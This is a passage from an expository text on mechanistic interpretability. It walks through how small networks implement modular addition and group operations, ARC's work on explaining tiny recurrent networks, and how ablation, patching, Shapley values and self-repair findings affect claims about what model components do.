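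The network soon got every training sum right but still did badly on the others, so it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose steeply to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed jump in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on similar tasks, and named it grokking.

### Addition by rotation

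Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. Let w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network first turns each input into a point on a circle:

a → (cos(wa), sin(wa))

b → (cos(wb), sin(wb))

The attention and MLP layers then combine the two points, using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

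sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This adds the two angles. The remainder takes care of itself, because a full turn leads back to the starting point. Finally, the network compares the result with each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The last step needs only a weighted sum of numbers the network has already computed. The cosine is 1 for the right answer and smaller for every other. The network does all this at several frequencies at once and adds up the results:

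score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where αₖ is the weight of frequency k.

As an example, take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. With all weights equal to 1, the scores are:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
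| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only about 0.38 higher than the runners-up. Adding frequency 2 widens the gap to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score close to the right one at one frequency score poorly at the other.

Extra frequencies matter much more when p = 113. A single frequency separates the right answer from the runner-up by only 0.0015, because the circle holds 113 points. The trained network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If each had a weight of 1, the right answer would score 5 and the runner-up about 2.6.

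### How good the evidence is

The network's weights fit this account closely. The table that turns inputs into lists of numbers contains only six sizable frequencies, and later layers use five of them. The weights that lead from the neurons to the scores can be built from ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of these five frequencies, with an error of under 0.55%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 behave much like simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The formula for the scores accounts for 95% of their variance.

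The researchers then replaced parts of the network with their formulas, which is close to the test Gao proposes for features. The intact network had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ on unseen sums. Replacing the 433 neurons raised the loss by 3%. Replacing the scores themselves lowered it to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the scores the formula leaves out apparently made the network slightly less accurate.

The researchers also ran ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing other frequencies did no harm. When the researchers removed everything the neurons contribute through the ten patterns, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 (ln 113) that results from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

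This explanation is unusually thorough because it describes what the main parts compute and predicts the effect of replacing them. It is still incomplete, since 79 neurons don't fit the formulas well and the researchers had to run the network to measure its accuracy.

### What happens before the jump

Knowing the algorithm also allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for it earlier in training. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in behaviour:

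- Restricted loss is the loss when the scores keep only the five important frequencies. It falls as the rotation algorithm improves.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when the scores lack those frequencies. It rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm for sums it had memorised.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, its ordinary loss barely changed on either training or unseen sums, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was gradually building the rotation algorithm. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000 it lost the memorised solution, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped only then.

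The likely cause is weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once both solutions fit the training sums, weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights, which here was the rotation algorithm. The networks didn't grok without weight decay or a similar penalty.

Vikrant Varma and colleagues extended the idea of competing solutions in 2023. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that their theory predicted two new effects, which they then confirmed. In "ungrokking", a network that has learned the general rule loses it again after further training on too little data. In "semi-grokking", the delayed jump leads to only partial accuracy. Confirming these predictions supports the theory more strongly than fitting an already known effect would.

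However, Nanda and colleagues could compute their progress measures only after they knew which frequencies the finished network used, and they could not predict when the jump would come. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), explaining the training dynamics as well as the finished algorithms remains an open problem.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar small transformers to add modulo 59 and found that some of them use a different algorithm for this task.

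They call the rotation algorithm the "clock". It has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, which a transformer can do with attention. Zhong and colleagues also trained a network whose attention weights were constant, so it couldn't multiply in this way. It learned to average the two points instead:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor is a direction that depends only on a + b. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle. To find the answer, the network has to work out which line the midpoint is on, like finding the right pair of opposite slices in a pizza. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones alone (ReLU neurons). The score is

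pizza score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor makes the two algorithms easy to tell apart. Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. At frequency 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in all three cases, but the pizza gives 1, 0.62 and 0.22. The pizza works poorly when the two inputs lie nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. Networks compensate by using several frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

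When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the constant-attention network's circles, the pizza formula explained more of the variance in the network's scores than the clock formula did, as expected (about 99% versus about 75%). Slightly changing one input's representation had nearly the same effect as changing the other's, as expected if the network only averages the two. In a network with ordinary attention, the two effects were much less alike.

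The 75% is worrying because someone who knew only the clock formula could easily have taken that formula for a decent explanation of a network that doesn't use the clock. Nanda and colleagues' account of their network still holds, because they had much more evidence than a fit to the scores, and Zhong and colleagues found the clock again in a network with ordinary attention. But knowing the task and a correct algorithm for it isn't enough to know what a network does. Zhong and colleagues also found sharp transitions between the two algorithms as they changed a network's width or how freely its attention could vary. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

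Whether the clock and pizza algorithms are different depends on the level of description. Both use circles, and both formulas contain cos(w(a + b − c)). *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues for a single, more abstract algorithm. This description could help researchers recognise the same algorithm in many networks, but they would still need the details of a particular network to predict which sums it gets wrong.

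### Rival accounts of the same networks

Researchers have also disagreed about the same kind of network. Addition modulo p is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Doing two rearrangements in a row is equivalent to doing a single one, and a network can learn to predict which one.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained such networks by generalising the rotation algorithm. Mathematicians can represent each element g of a group by a matrix ρ(g), so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining elements. On this account, the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and gives each answer z the score

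trace(ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z)⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when z is the right answer. In the case of modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so this is Nanda and colleagues' score again.

Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same networks in 2024 and concluded instead that a typical neuron tests one simple fact, such as whether the combined rearrangement moves object 2 to place 4. If it doesn't, the neuron raises the scores of the answers that also don't move object 2 there.

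In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but hadn't worked out how the neurons combine. The first team's account didn't explain how the network multiplies matrices. The second team's account allowed many values for the weights, including some that would make the network fail.

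Wu and colleagues noticed that the matrices reorder a small set of vectors. For S₅, a common version of this set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and reordering the five objects reorders the vectors in the same way. The network has one neuron, or several that together do the same job, for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors.

The reason this works is easiest to see from the total score. Let h be the rearrangement x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which leaves everything in place exactly when z is the right answer. If the five vectors have length 1, Wu and colleagues' formula for the circuit simplifies to

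score(z) = R/4 − (5/4) × Σ ReLU(a · (hv − v))

where the sum runs over the five vectors v, hv is the vector that h puts in the place of v, a is a fixed direction, and R is the same for every answer. When z is right, no vector moves and the sum is zero. When z is wrong, some vectors move up along the direction a and others move down by the same total amount. ReLU keeps only the upward moves, so the sum is positive and the wrong answer gets a lower score. The right answer therefore always wins, provided that no two vectors are at the same height.

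This account also explains a puzzling result from the 2023 paper. S₅ has two representations by four-dimensional matrices, and networks learn one much more often than the other. The more common one needs a set of at least 5 vectors, and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10 vectors, and therefore 100 neurons.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using each one to prove that a network is accurate. Running all 14,400 pairs of inputs would give the accuracy of such a small network, but a good explanation should offer a shortcut. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and computes how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. It then computes an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than that limit, the real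 network must be right.

They trained 100 networks on S₅. Running every pair through a network took an average of 2.2 seconds, while the proof based on the new account took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and gave no guarantee for roughly half. The account based on testing simple facts gave no guarantee for any network.

Many of the failures had identifiable causes. In some networks the direction a varied between neurons, and those networks had higher loss and larger weights, as if training had got stuck in a worse solution. In others, some of the vector pairs were missing. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. They would probably have claimed more without the proofs, because all the networks showed the patterns that the two earlier teams had described.

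A failed proof is weaker evidence against an explanation than a successful proof is for it. The program has to use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, so a partly correct explanation can still produce a guarantee of 0%. But a successful proof is much more convincing than a good statistical fit.

Another standard is whether someone can rewrite the network as a readable program. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automatically turned small recurrent networks into Python code and solved 32 of 62 simple tasks this way. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) translated small transformers into RASP, a programming language designed to imitate them. It selected transformers that still work on inputs longer than those in training, which makes the task easier because such networks are more likely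 to have learned a short general rule.

### AlgZoo and the second-largest number

Most of the networks in ARC's AlgZoo collection remain unexplained, even though they are much smaller than the ones that add numbers or combine rearrangements. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of n random numbers and find the position of the second largest. In the list 0.3, 1.2, −0.5, for example, the second largest number is in the first position.

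These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and keep a memory of d numbers. Let hₜ be the memory after t inputs and xₜ the next input. The network computes

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)

scores = W_oh hₙ

The matrix W_hi has d entries, one for each number in the memory. W_hh has d², because each number in the memory can affect every other. W_oh has nd, because each of the n positions needs a score. The total is

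d + d² + nd

A network with d = 2 and n = 2 has 10 parameters, one with d = 4 and n = 3 has 32, and one with d = 16 and n = 10 has 432.

ARC uses the term "mechanistic estimate" for an accuracy estimate deduced from the weights alone. Such an estimate resembles Wu and colleagues' proofs but is less strict, because it doesn't have to be guaranteed. It can rely on the assumption that small errors roughly cancel out unless there is reason to expect otherwise.

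The network with 10 parameters shows how this works. With only two numbers, the second largest is simply the smaller one. ARC wrote a perfect network by hand, whose memory ends up holding

ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

Whichever of these is positive shows which number is smaller. The trained network does almost the same. The difference between its two scores is always of the form

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

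where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of possible inputs. In four of the regions, ARC only has to check which of the two is larger to know that the network is right. In the other two, the network compares the numbers correctly only if a₀ and a₁ are equal, and training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes when the numbers are almost the same. Simple geometry gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which matches the measured rate.

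### Counting surprises

Surprise accounting is ARC's method for counting the bits of surprise in an explanation. Correctly predicting a coin toss carries one bit of surprise, and an event with a 1 in 2,048 chance carries 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048.

The total has two parts: the surprising facts that the explanation relies on, and any surprise that remains once the explanation has been given. For the network with 10 parameters, ARC counts:

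- 14 bits for the signs of the 10 parameters and for whether each of the 4 entries of W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size;
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in the four easy regions;
- 22 bits for the two near-perfect matches, at 11 bits each;
- about 0 bits for what remains, because the estimate is almost exact.

The total is about 40 bits. The explanation meets ARC's standard for full understanding only if training supplied at least that many bits of optimisation. If finding a network this good would take about 2⁴⁰ random tries, training accounts for all 40 bits and no coincidence is left unexplained. ARC thinks this is plausible but hasn't measured it. The standard defines precisely what needs explaining, but the number of bits that training supplies is hard to determine.

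For this network, ARC checked every region separately. This can't work for long lists, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, which is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands that network, but is less sure of this than it is for the 10-parameter one.

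### The network with 432 parameters

The next network that ARC studied closely finds the second largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC understands part of it. Two of its 16 neurons keep track of the largest number so far, and they follow these equations almost exactly:

mₜ₊₁ = ReLU(mₜ + gₜ)

gₜ₊₁ = ReLU(xₜ − mₜ − gₜ)

Suppose the inputs are 2, 5 and 3. After the first, m = 0 and g = 2. After the second, m = 2 and g = 3, and after the third, m = 5 and g = 0. The sum m + g is always the largest number so far (or zero, if all the numbers are negative).

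Three other neurons extend this system. Two of them help track what the maximum would be without one particular input. This is useful because leaving out an input lowers the maximum only if that input was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that is right 99% of the time.

The other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match most of them to anything in its handmade version. Its formulas for the first five are also approximate, and the errors grow as it adds more complicated neurons. ARC has therefore explained some features but has no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. People who took up the problem after January 2026 described how more of the neurons behave, but they did so largely by fitting formulas to observed activity, which doesn't meet ARC's standard either.

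The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Researchers could largely explain a network with 226,000 parameters but not one with 432. One reason is that ARC's standard for explaining the smaller network is stricter. Nanda and colleagues would not have met it either, since they measured their network's accuracy instead of deducing it. Another reason is that the adding network has 512 neurons for five frequencies, enough to keep each frequency mostly separate. ARC's handmade network needs 22 neurons, but the trained one has only 16, so it probably has to use some of them for several purposes. Gao and colleagues likewise found that enlarging a network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made its circuits simpler.

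### Competing with random sampling

ARC also has an easier test than full understanding, which is whether a mechanistic estimate is more accurate than random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling means running the network on random inputs and counting how often it is right. If the true accuracy is q, the typical error after N samples is

√(q(1 − q)/N)

For the network with 432 parameters, 10,000 samples give an error of about 0.2 percentage points. Each sample takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a computer can process all 10,000 samples in well under a second. No one at ARC could match this with a mechanistic estimate in January 2026, and ARC said that doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

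Sampling is much less useful for rare events. The network with 10 parameters makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries, so measuring its error rate by sampling takes tens of thousands of runs, while ARC's estimate takes a few operations. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the rare event is a catastrophe caused by an AI system, which might never appear in any feasible number of tests.

ARC's main published progress since January is the method, mentioned earlier, for wide networks with random weights. It follows an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of following individual inputs. It starts by treating the activity in each layer as if it followed a bell curve, then corrects for the most important deviations. For a network n neurons wide, ARC proved that its best method can reach a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling, as long as the network is wide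 enough for its depth. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. (It often took longer on real hardware, because ARC hadn't optimised the code.)

Training makes the problem harder because deviations that the method ignores can become very important. ARC hopes to solve this by updating the explanation a little at every training step, but expects that to be much harder than the work on random networks. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* also offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods. The contest uses random networks too, so even a very good entry wouldn't explain the 432-parameter network.

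In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any other way of estimating a network's behaviour, given a record of how training chose the weights. If so, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The conjecture is very bold, because the field can't yet produce such an estimate for a network that picks the second largest of ten numbers. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives better than even odds that finding explanations is much harder than training the networks, and puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

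## What removing a component shows

Nobody can yet deduce a large model's accuracy from its weights, so researchers mostly test their explanations by experiment. The standard experiment is a silencing ablation, in which they switch off one part of the model and measure how its performance changes. A very active part may contribute little, so recording activity is easier but can mislead. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, attribute this mismatch to the later parts of a network, which transform the signals they receive.

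### What to put in a part's place

If r is the value that replaces a part's activity, the effect of the part is the expected rise in loss:

effect = (average loss with the part's activity set to r) − (average loss of the intact model)

The result depends on r, and researchers use at least five kinds of replacement:

- zero;
- the part's mean activity over the inputs of the task;
- its activity on another input, chosen at random (resampling);
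- its activity on a matched input that differs only in the detail under study, such as the names in a sentence;
- the constant that raises the loss least.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) proposed replacing a component's output with the constant that harms the model's performance least, a method they called optimal ablation. They find the constant by gradient descent while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

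The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a part's activity is 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half, and the network has to output exactly that number, with the squared error as its loss. The effects are:

| Replacement | Effect |
|---|---|
| Zero | (4² + 6²)/2 = 26 |
| Mean, which is 5 | (1² + 1²)/2 = 1 |
| Random other input | (0² + 2²)/2 = 2 |
| Best constant, also 5 | (1² + 1²)/2 = 1 |

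The part only distinguishes two kinds of input, and losing that distinction does 1 point of damage. Setting the part's activity to zero does another 25 points of damage because its activity is normally far from zero.

Li and Janson call these two kinds of damage deletion, the loss of what the part carried about the input, and spoofing, the harm caused by false information in the replacement. A resampled value can make the model treat the input as a different one. Setting the part's activity to zero can create a combination of activities that never occurred in training, so the later layers were never trained to respond sensibly to it. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* raises the same concern in neuroscience, warning that an intervention can put a brain into states it would not otherwise enter.

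Replacing a component's output with the best constant hurts performance no more than any other replacement that carries no information about the input. The harm from a random replacement is the average of the harm from each value it could take, and none of those values does less harm than the best constant.

Li and Janson compared the replacements in GPT-2-small on sentences such as "Mary and John were in the kitchen, and Mary passed the salt to", where the right answer is "John". Researchers had explained this behaviour in 2022 with more than two dozen attention heads. For the median head or MLP block, optimal ablation had 33% of the effect of mean ablation, 18% of the effect of resampling, and 11% of the effect of zero ablation, so most of the damage from a typical zero ablation was spoofing.

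The ranking of components by importance also changed with the ablation method. Matched inputs are a good standard where researchers can construct them, because they change little else. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from matched inputs, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

How good a circuit looks also depends on r, the replacement used for everything outside the circuit. When Li and Janson used means, resampled values or matched inputs, an automatic search found circuits that were smaller than the hand-analysed one for the name task and had about 85% lower loss. With the best constants, a search could lower the loss by only 29% at the same size. The hand-analysed circuit therefore looks poor under the first three replacements but fairly close to the best possible under the fourth.

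However, mean and optimal ablation measure the information a part carries about the input, so they miss a constant output that the model needs. If a part's activity is always 5, both methods replace it with 5 and find no effect, even if the model would break without that output. Zero ablation can reveal this need, but can't separate it from the effects of spoofing.

### Patching and scrubbing

Activation patching is a more targeted test than ablation. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, then copy the activity of one part from one run into the other. Copying from the altered run into the original tests whether the part matters, much as an ablation does. Copying from the original run into the altered one tests whether the part can restore the original answer. Restoration is usually better evidence about what a part carries, because far fewer changes can restore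 the right answer than can ruin it.

Even the result of a restoration test depends on how researchers removed the information. Li and Janson studied how GPT-2-XL recalls facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Adding random noise to the tokens that name the subject, an older method, lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%. Replacing those tokens with a fitted constant lowered it to 8.7%. Li and Janson then restored the original activity at the last token in groups of five neighbouring attention layers. The noise made the recall look weaker and more spread out across layers than the constant did. After the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. After the noise, no group recovered more than 20.2%, while groups in the middle of the model seemed to contribute more than they did with the constant (7.0% compared with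 1.7%).

In causal scrubbing, researchers test a whole explanation at once. Suppose they think that one attention head carries only whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and that nothing else in the model matters for choosing between "is" and "are". When the subject is "dogs", they replace the head's activity with its activity on another sentence with a plural subject. They also replace everything they consider irrelevant with activity from random sentences. If the explanation is right, the model should choose the verb about as well as before. If it does worse, the head carries something more or another part matters.

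This test is much stricter than silencing the head, which would show only whether the head matters, not what information it carries. It still doesn't prove the explanation correct, because two mistakes in an explanation can cancel out, and a different explanation might also pass.

### When either of two parts is enough

Ablation and patching can both miss important parts if researchers change only one part at a time. Suppose parts A and B can each do the same job alone. Removing either one does no harm because the other still works, so researchers who test them separately would conclude that neither matters, even though the model can't do the job with both removed.

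One remedy is the Shapley value, which economists use to divide a group's earnings fairly. If parts are added to an empty network one at a time, a part's Shapley value is the performance gained when it is added, averaged over every possible order. If A comes before B, A adds all the performance and B adds none. If B comes first, B adds all of it, so each part's value is half the total. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applies this method to image networks by setting the missing neurons to zero.

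Shapley values alone don't reveal redundancy, as three simple cases show:

| | Drop from removing A | Drop from removing B | Drop from removing both | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Both parts are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Only A matters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |

Two components that back each other up get the same values as two that must work together. To tell these cases apart, researchers can take the drop in performance from removing both components and subtract the drops from removing each one alone. The result is 1 if either component is enough and −1 if both are necessary.

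Shapley values are also hard to compute exactly, because a network with n parts has 2ⁿ possible combinations, or about a billion for the digit classifier with 30 hidden units. Researchers therefore estimate them from a random sample of removal orders.

### From one hidden neuron to 56 billion parameters

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared removing single components with removing combinations of them in a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The network has 12 inputs, one hidden neuron and six outputs, one for each action. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person.

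When Fakhar and Hilgetag silenced one neuron at a time, the output neuron for doing nothing seemed unimportant, because silencing it did almost no harm. But when they cut one connection at a time, the most damaging cut was that neuron's connection to itself. This cut was very harmful, even though silencing the whole neuron had removed the same connection and ten others.

The neuron's connection to itself inhibits it. Without that connection, one of the inputs drives the neuron so strongly that the network keeps outputting "do nothing". Cutting that input as well restores the score. Cutting only the input has little effect, because the inhibition already keeps the neuron quiet. Physiologists first described a similar effect in cats, in which a second brain lesion restores some of the function lost to the first.

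Shapley values ranked the do-nothing neuron as the most important and gave the input connection a large negative value. This showed Fakhar and Hilgetag where to look, but they had to examine the neurons' activity to find the mechanism. The ranking isn't simply more correct than the one from single removals, because a Shapley value mostly describes badly damaged networks. On average, half of the other parts are missing when a part is added. The single removal correctly shows that almost nothing would happen to the intact network without its do-nothing neuron.

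Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the method to larger networks. They first trained digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons, some with a penalty on large weights and some without. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance in the networks with the penalty, but only to 50% in the others. The training method therefore partly determines how much a network depends on a few neurons, even when the task and the design are the same.

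Mixtral 8x7B is a language model with 56 billion parameters. Each of its 32 layers has eight separate MLP blocks, called "experts", and a router chooses among them for each token. Silencing one expert in an early layer cut average accuracy on simple questions by 16% from its usual 87.8%, while silencing the other seven in that layer made little difference.

The model normally solved about 65% of school maths problems. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered its accuracy by 14%, and removing a single top expert lowered it by about as much. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. Removing the lowest-ranked expert raised accuracy slightly, perhaps because the router sometimes chose it when another expert would have done better.

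Sampling combinations is therefore feasible in a large model. But the early expert would also have stood out if components had been removed one at a time, so this result is weak evidence that large models need the method. Self-repair is much stronger evidence.

### Language models that compensate for damage

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer of a language model was disabled, another layer compensated. It also describes late MLP layers that normally lower the probability of the most likely next token. These results were surprising because the models were trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a model during training and so encourages the model to develop backups.

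Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same self-repair in models of several families and sizes, on ordinary training text. On average, other parts of the model didn't fully restore a removed head's direct effect. The amount of repair varied greatly between prompts, and on some it exceeded the head's original effect.

One simple cause is the normalization layer that divides the residual stream by its overall size before the model computes its output. If a head writes a vector of length 3 and everything else writes a vector of length 4 at a right angle to it, the overall size is 5. Without the head it is 4, so everything else counts for 25% more. The other cause Rushing and Nanda identified is a small set of neurons that normally oppose a head's output and stop opposing it when the head is removed.

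Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much removing a component can understate its role. In GPT-2-small, three heads are largely responsible for writing the right name in the task with Mary and John. The model's score for the right name is normally 2.57 higher than its score for the other name. Removing all three heads lowered this margin by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

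Gong and colleagues also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can give the same result as an irrelevant part in every measurement of a single part in the intact model. They therefore measure each candidate's effect twice, before and after removing the main heads, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

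Two further tests make this result convincing. When Gong and colleagues removed other trios of heads at similar depths, whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing. This suggests that the backups are specific to the heads they replace. When they removed the main heads but froze the candidate backups at their normal output so that these couldn't respond, the margin fell sharply.

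### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on when researchers remove a part. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons by a factor λ, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. They then measured how much each later part contributed to the right verdict, and found that most followed a straight line:

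contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the signal is absent, and γ is its response to the signal. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ accounted for 65–91% of the variance at two held-out values.

A part with a negative slope opposes the signal all the time, so removing the signal removes what the part was opposing. Zero, mean and resampled replacements each set λ to a value that varies from prompt to prompt, which would help explain why repair looks so erratic.

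This account fits the finding of dormant backups. If own is 2 and γ is −2, the part contributes nothing when λ is 1 and 2 when λ is 0, so it looks dormant in the intact model even though its response never changes. On the name task in GPT-2-small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach behaved as counterweights. However, the straight line held only between −1 and 1, and Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose outputs favour or oppose words for true and false, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

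*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed ten heads, one by one, from a model with 410 million parameters. As they removed more heads, the backup heads responded more strongly, and the heads that suppress copying nearly stopped suppressing it. This gradual change fits the idea of counterweights. But cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backups didn't reproduce the response, so it must depend partly on signals that travel through other parts of the model.

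### The Donkey Kong transistor

Redundancy makes important parts look unimportant, but researchers can also make the opposite mistake and assign a part far too specific a role. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* using the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers understand the chip completely, so it has the main advantage of a toy model, which is that the right answer is known.

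Jonas and Kording simulated the chip and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking each time whether the chip could still start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped at least one game but not all three, and some of these removals stopped only one.

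No transistor on the chip is specific to a particular game. Transistors form simple circuits, such as one that adds two binary digits, and removing a transistor makes only Donkey Kong fail if the other games don't use its circuit while starting up. The usual logic of lesion studies would label this a Donkey Kong transistor, but testing a fourth game would probably show that the label is wrong.

The measurements were correct, and the removals were more precise than brain surgery allows. The mistake was describing a part's function in terms of the tasks the experimenters had chosen. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Such a task is much easier to set up in a minimal system than in a large language model.

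### Circuits that serve every task

Language models have a similar problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. An automatic method picked the most important 10% of parts for each example. The circuit for a task consisted of the parts picked in at least half of the examples.

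When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuits were consistent and would have met the usual standards. For the median model and task, 89% of the circuit for one example belonged to the circuit for the whole task. For most tasks, removing the circuit also did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and mix of parts.

The circuits weren't specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks, which probably do general work that nearly every task needs. Addition was an exception. Removing the parts found only in the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

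Circuits made of single neurons had the opposite problem. Removing a task's own circuit did 29 points more damage than removing another task's, but only about 4% of the neurons picked for one example were in the task's circuit. Such a circuit may contain neurons that matter for particular sums without showing how the model adds.

The choice of search method mattered more than it should. Two methods applied to the same task found circuits that shared only 23% of their combined parts, while the better-known method applied to two different tasks found circuits that shared 56%. This is a serious problem for claims that rest on an automatic search alone. It is a weaker objection to circuits that researchers have examined closely, such as the one for closing a string, because the explanations of those circuits also predict particular errors.

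### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Testing many components makes some look important by chance. Suppose a researcher removes 1,000 irrelevant components, one at a time, and accepts any effect large enough that chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. About 50 components will seem to matter. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions. They had run so many statistical tests that some were bound to succeed by chance.

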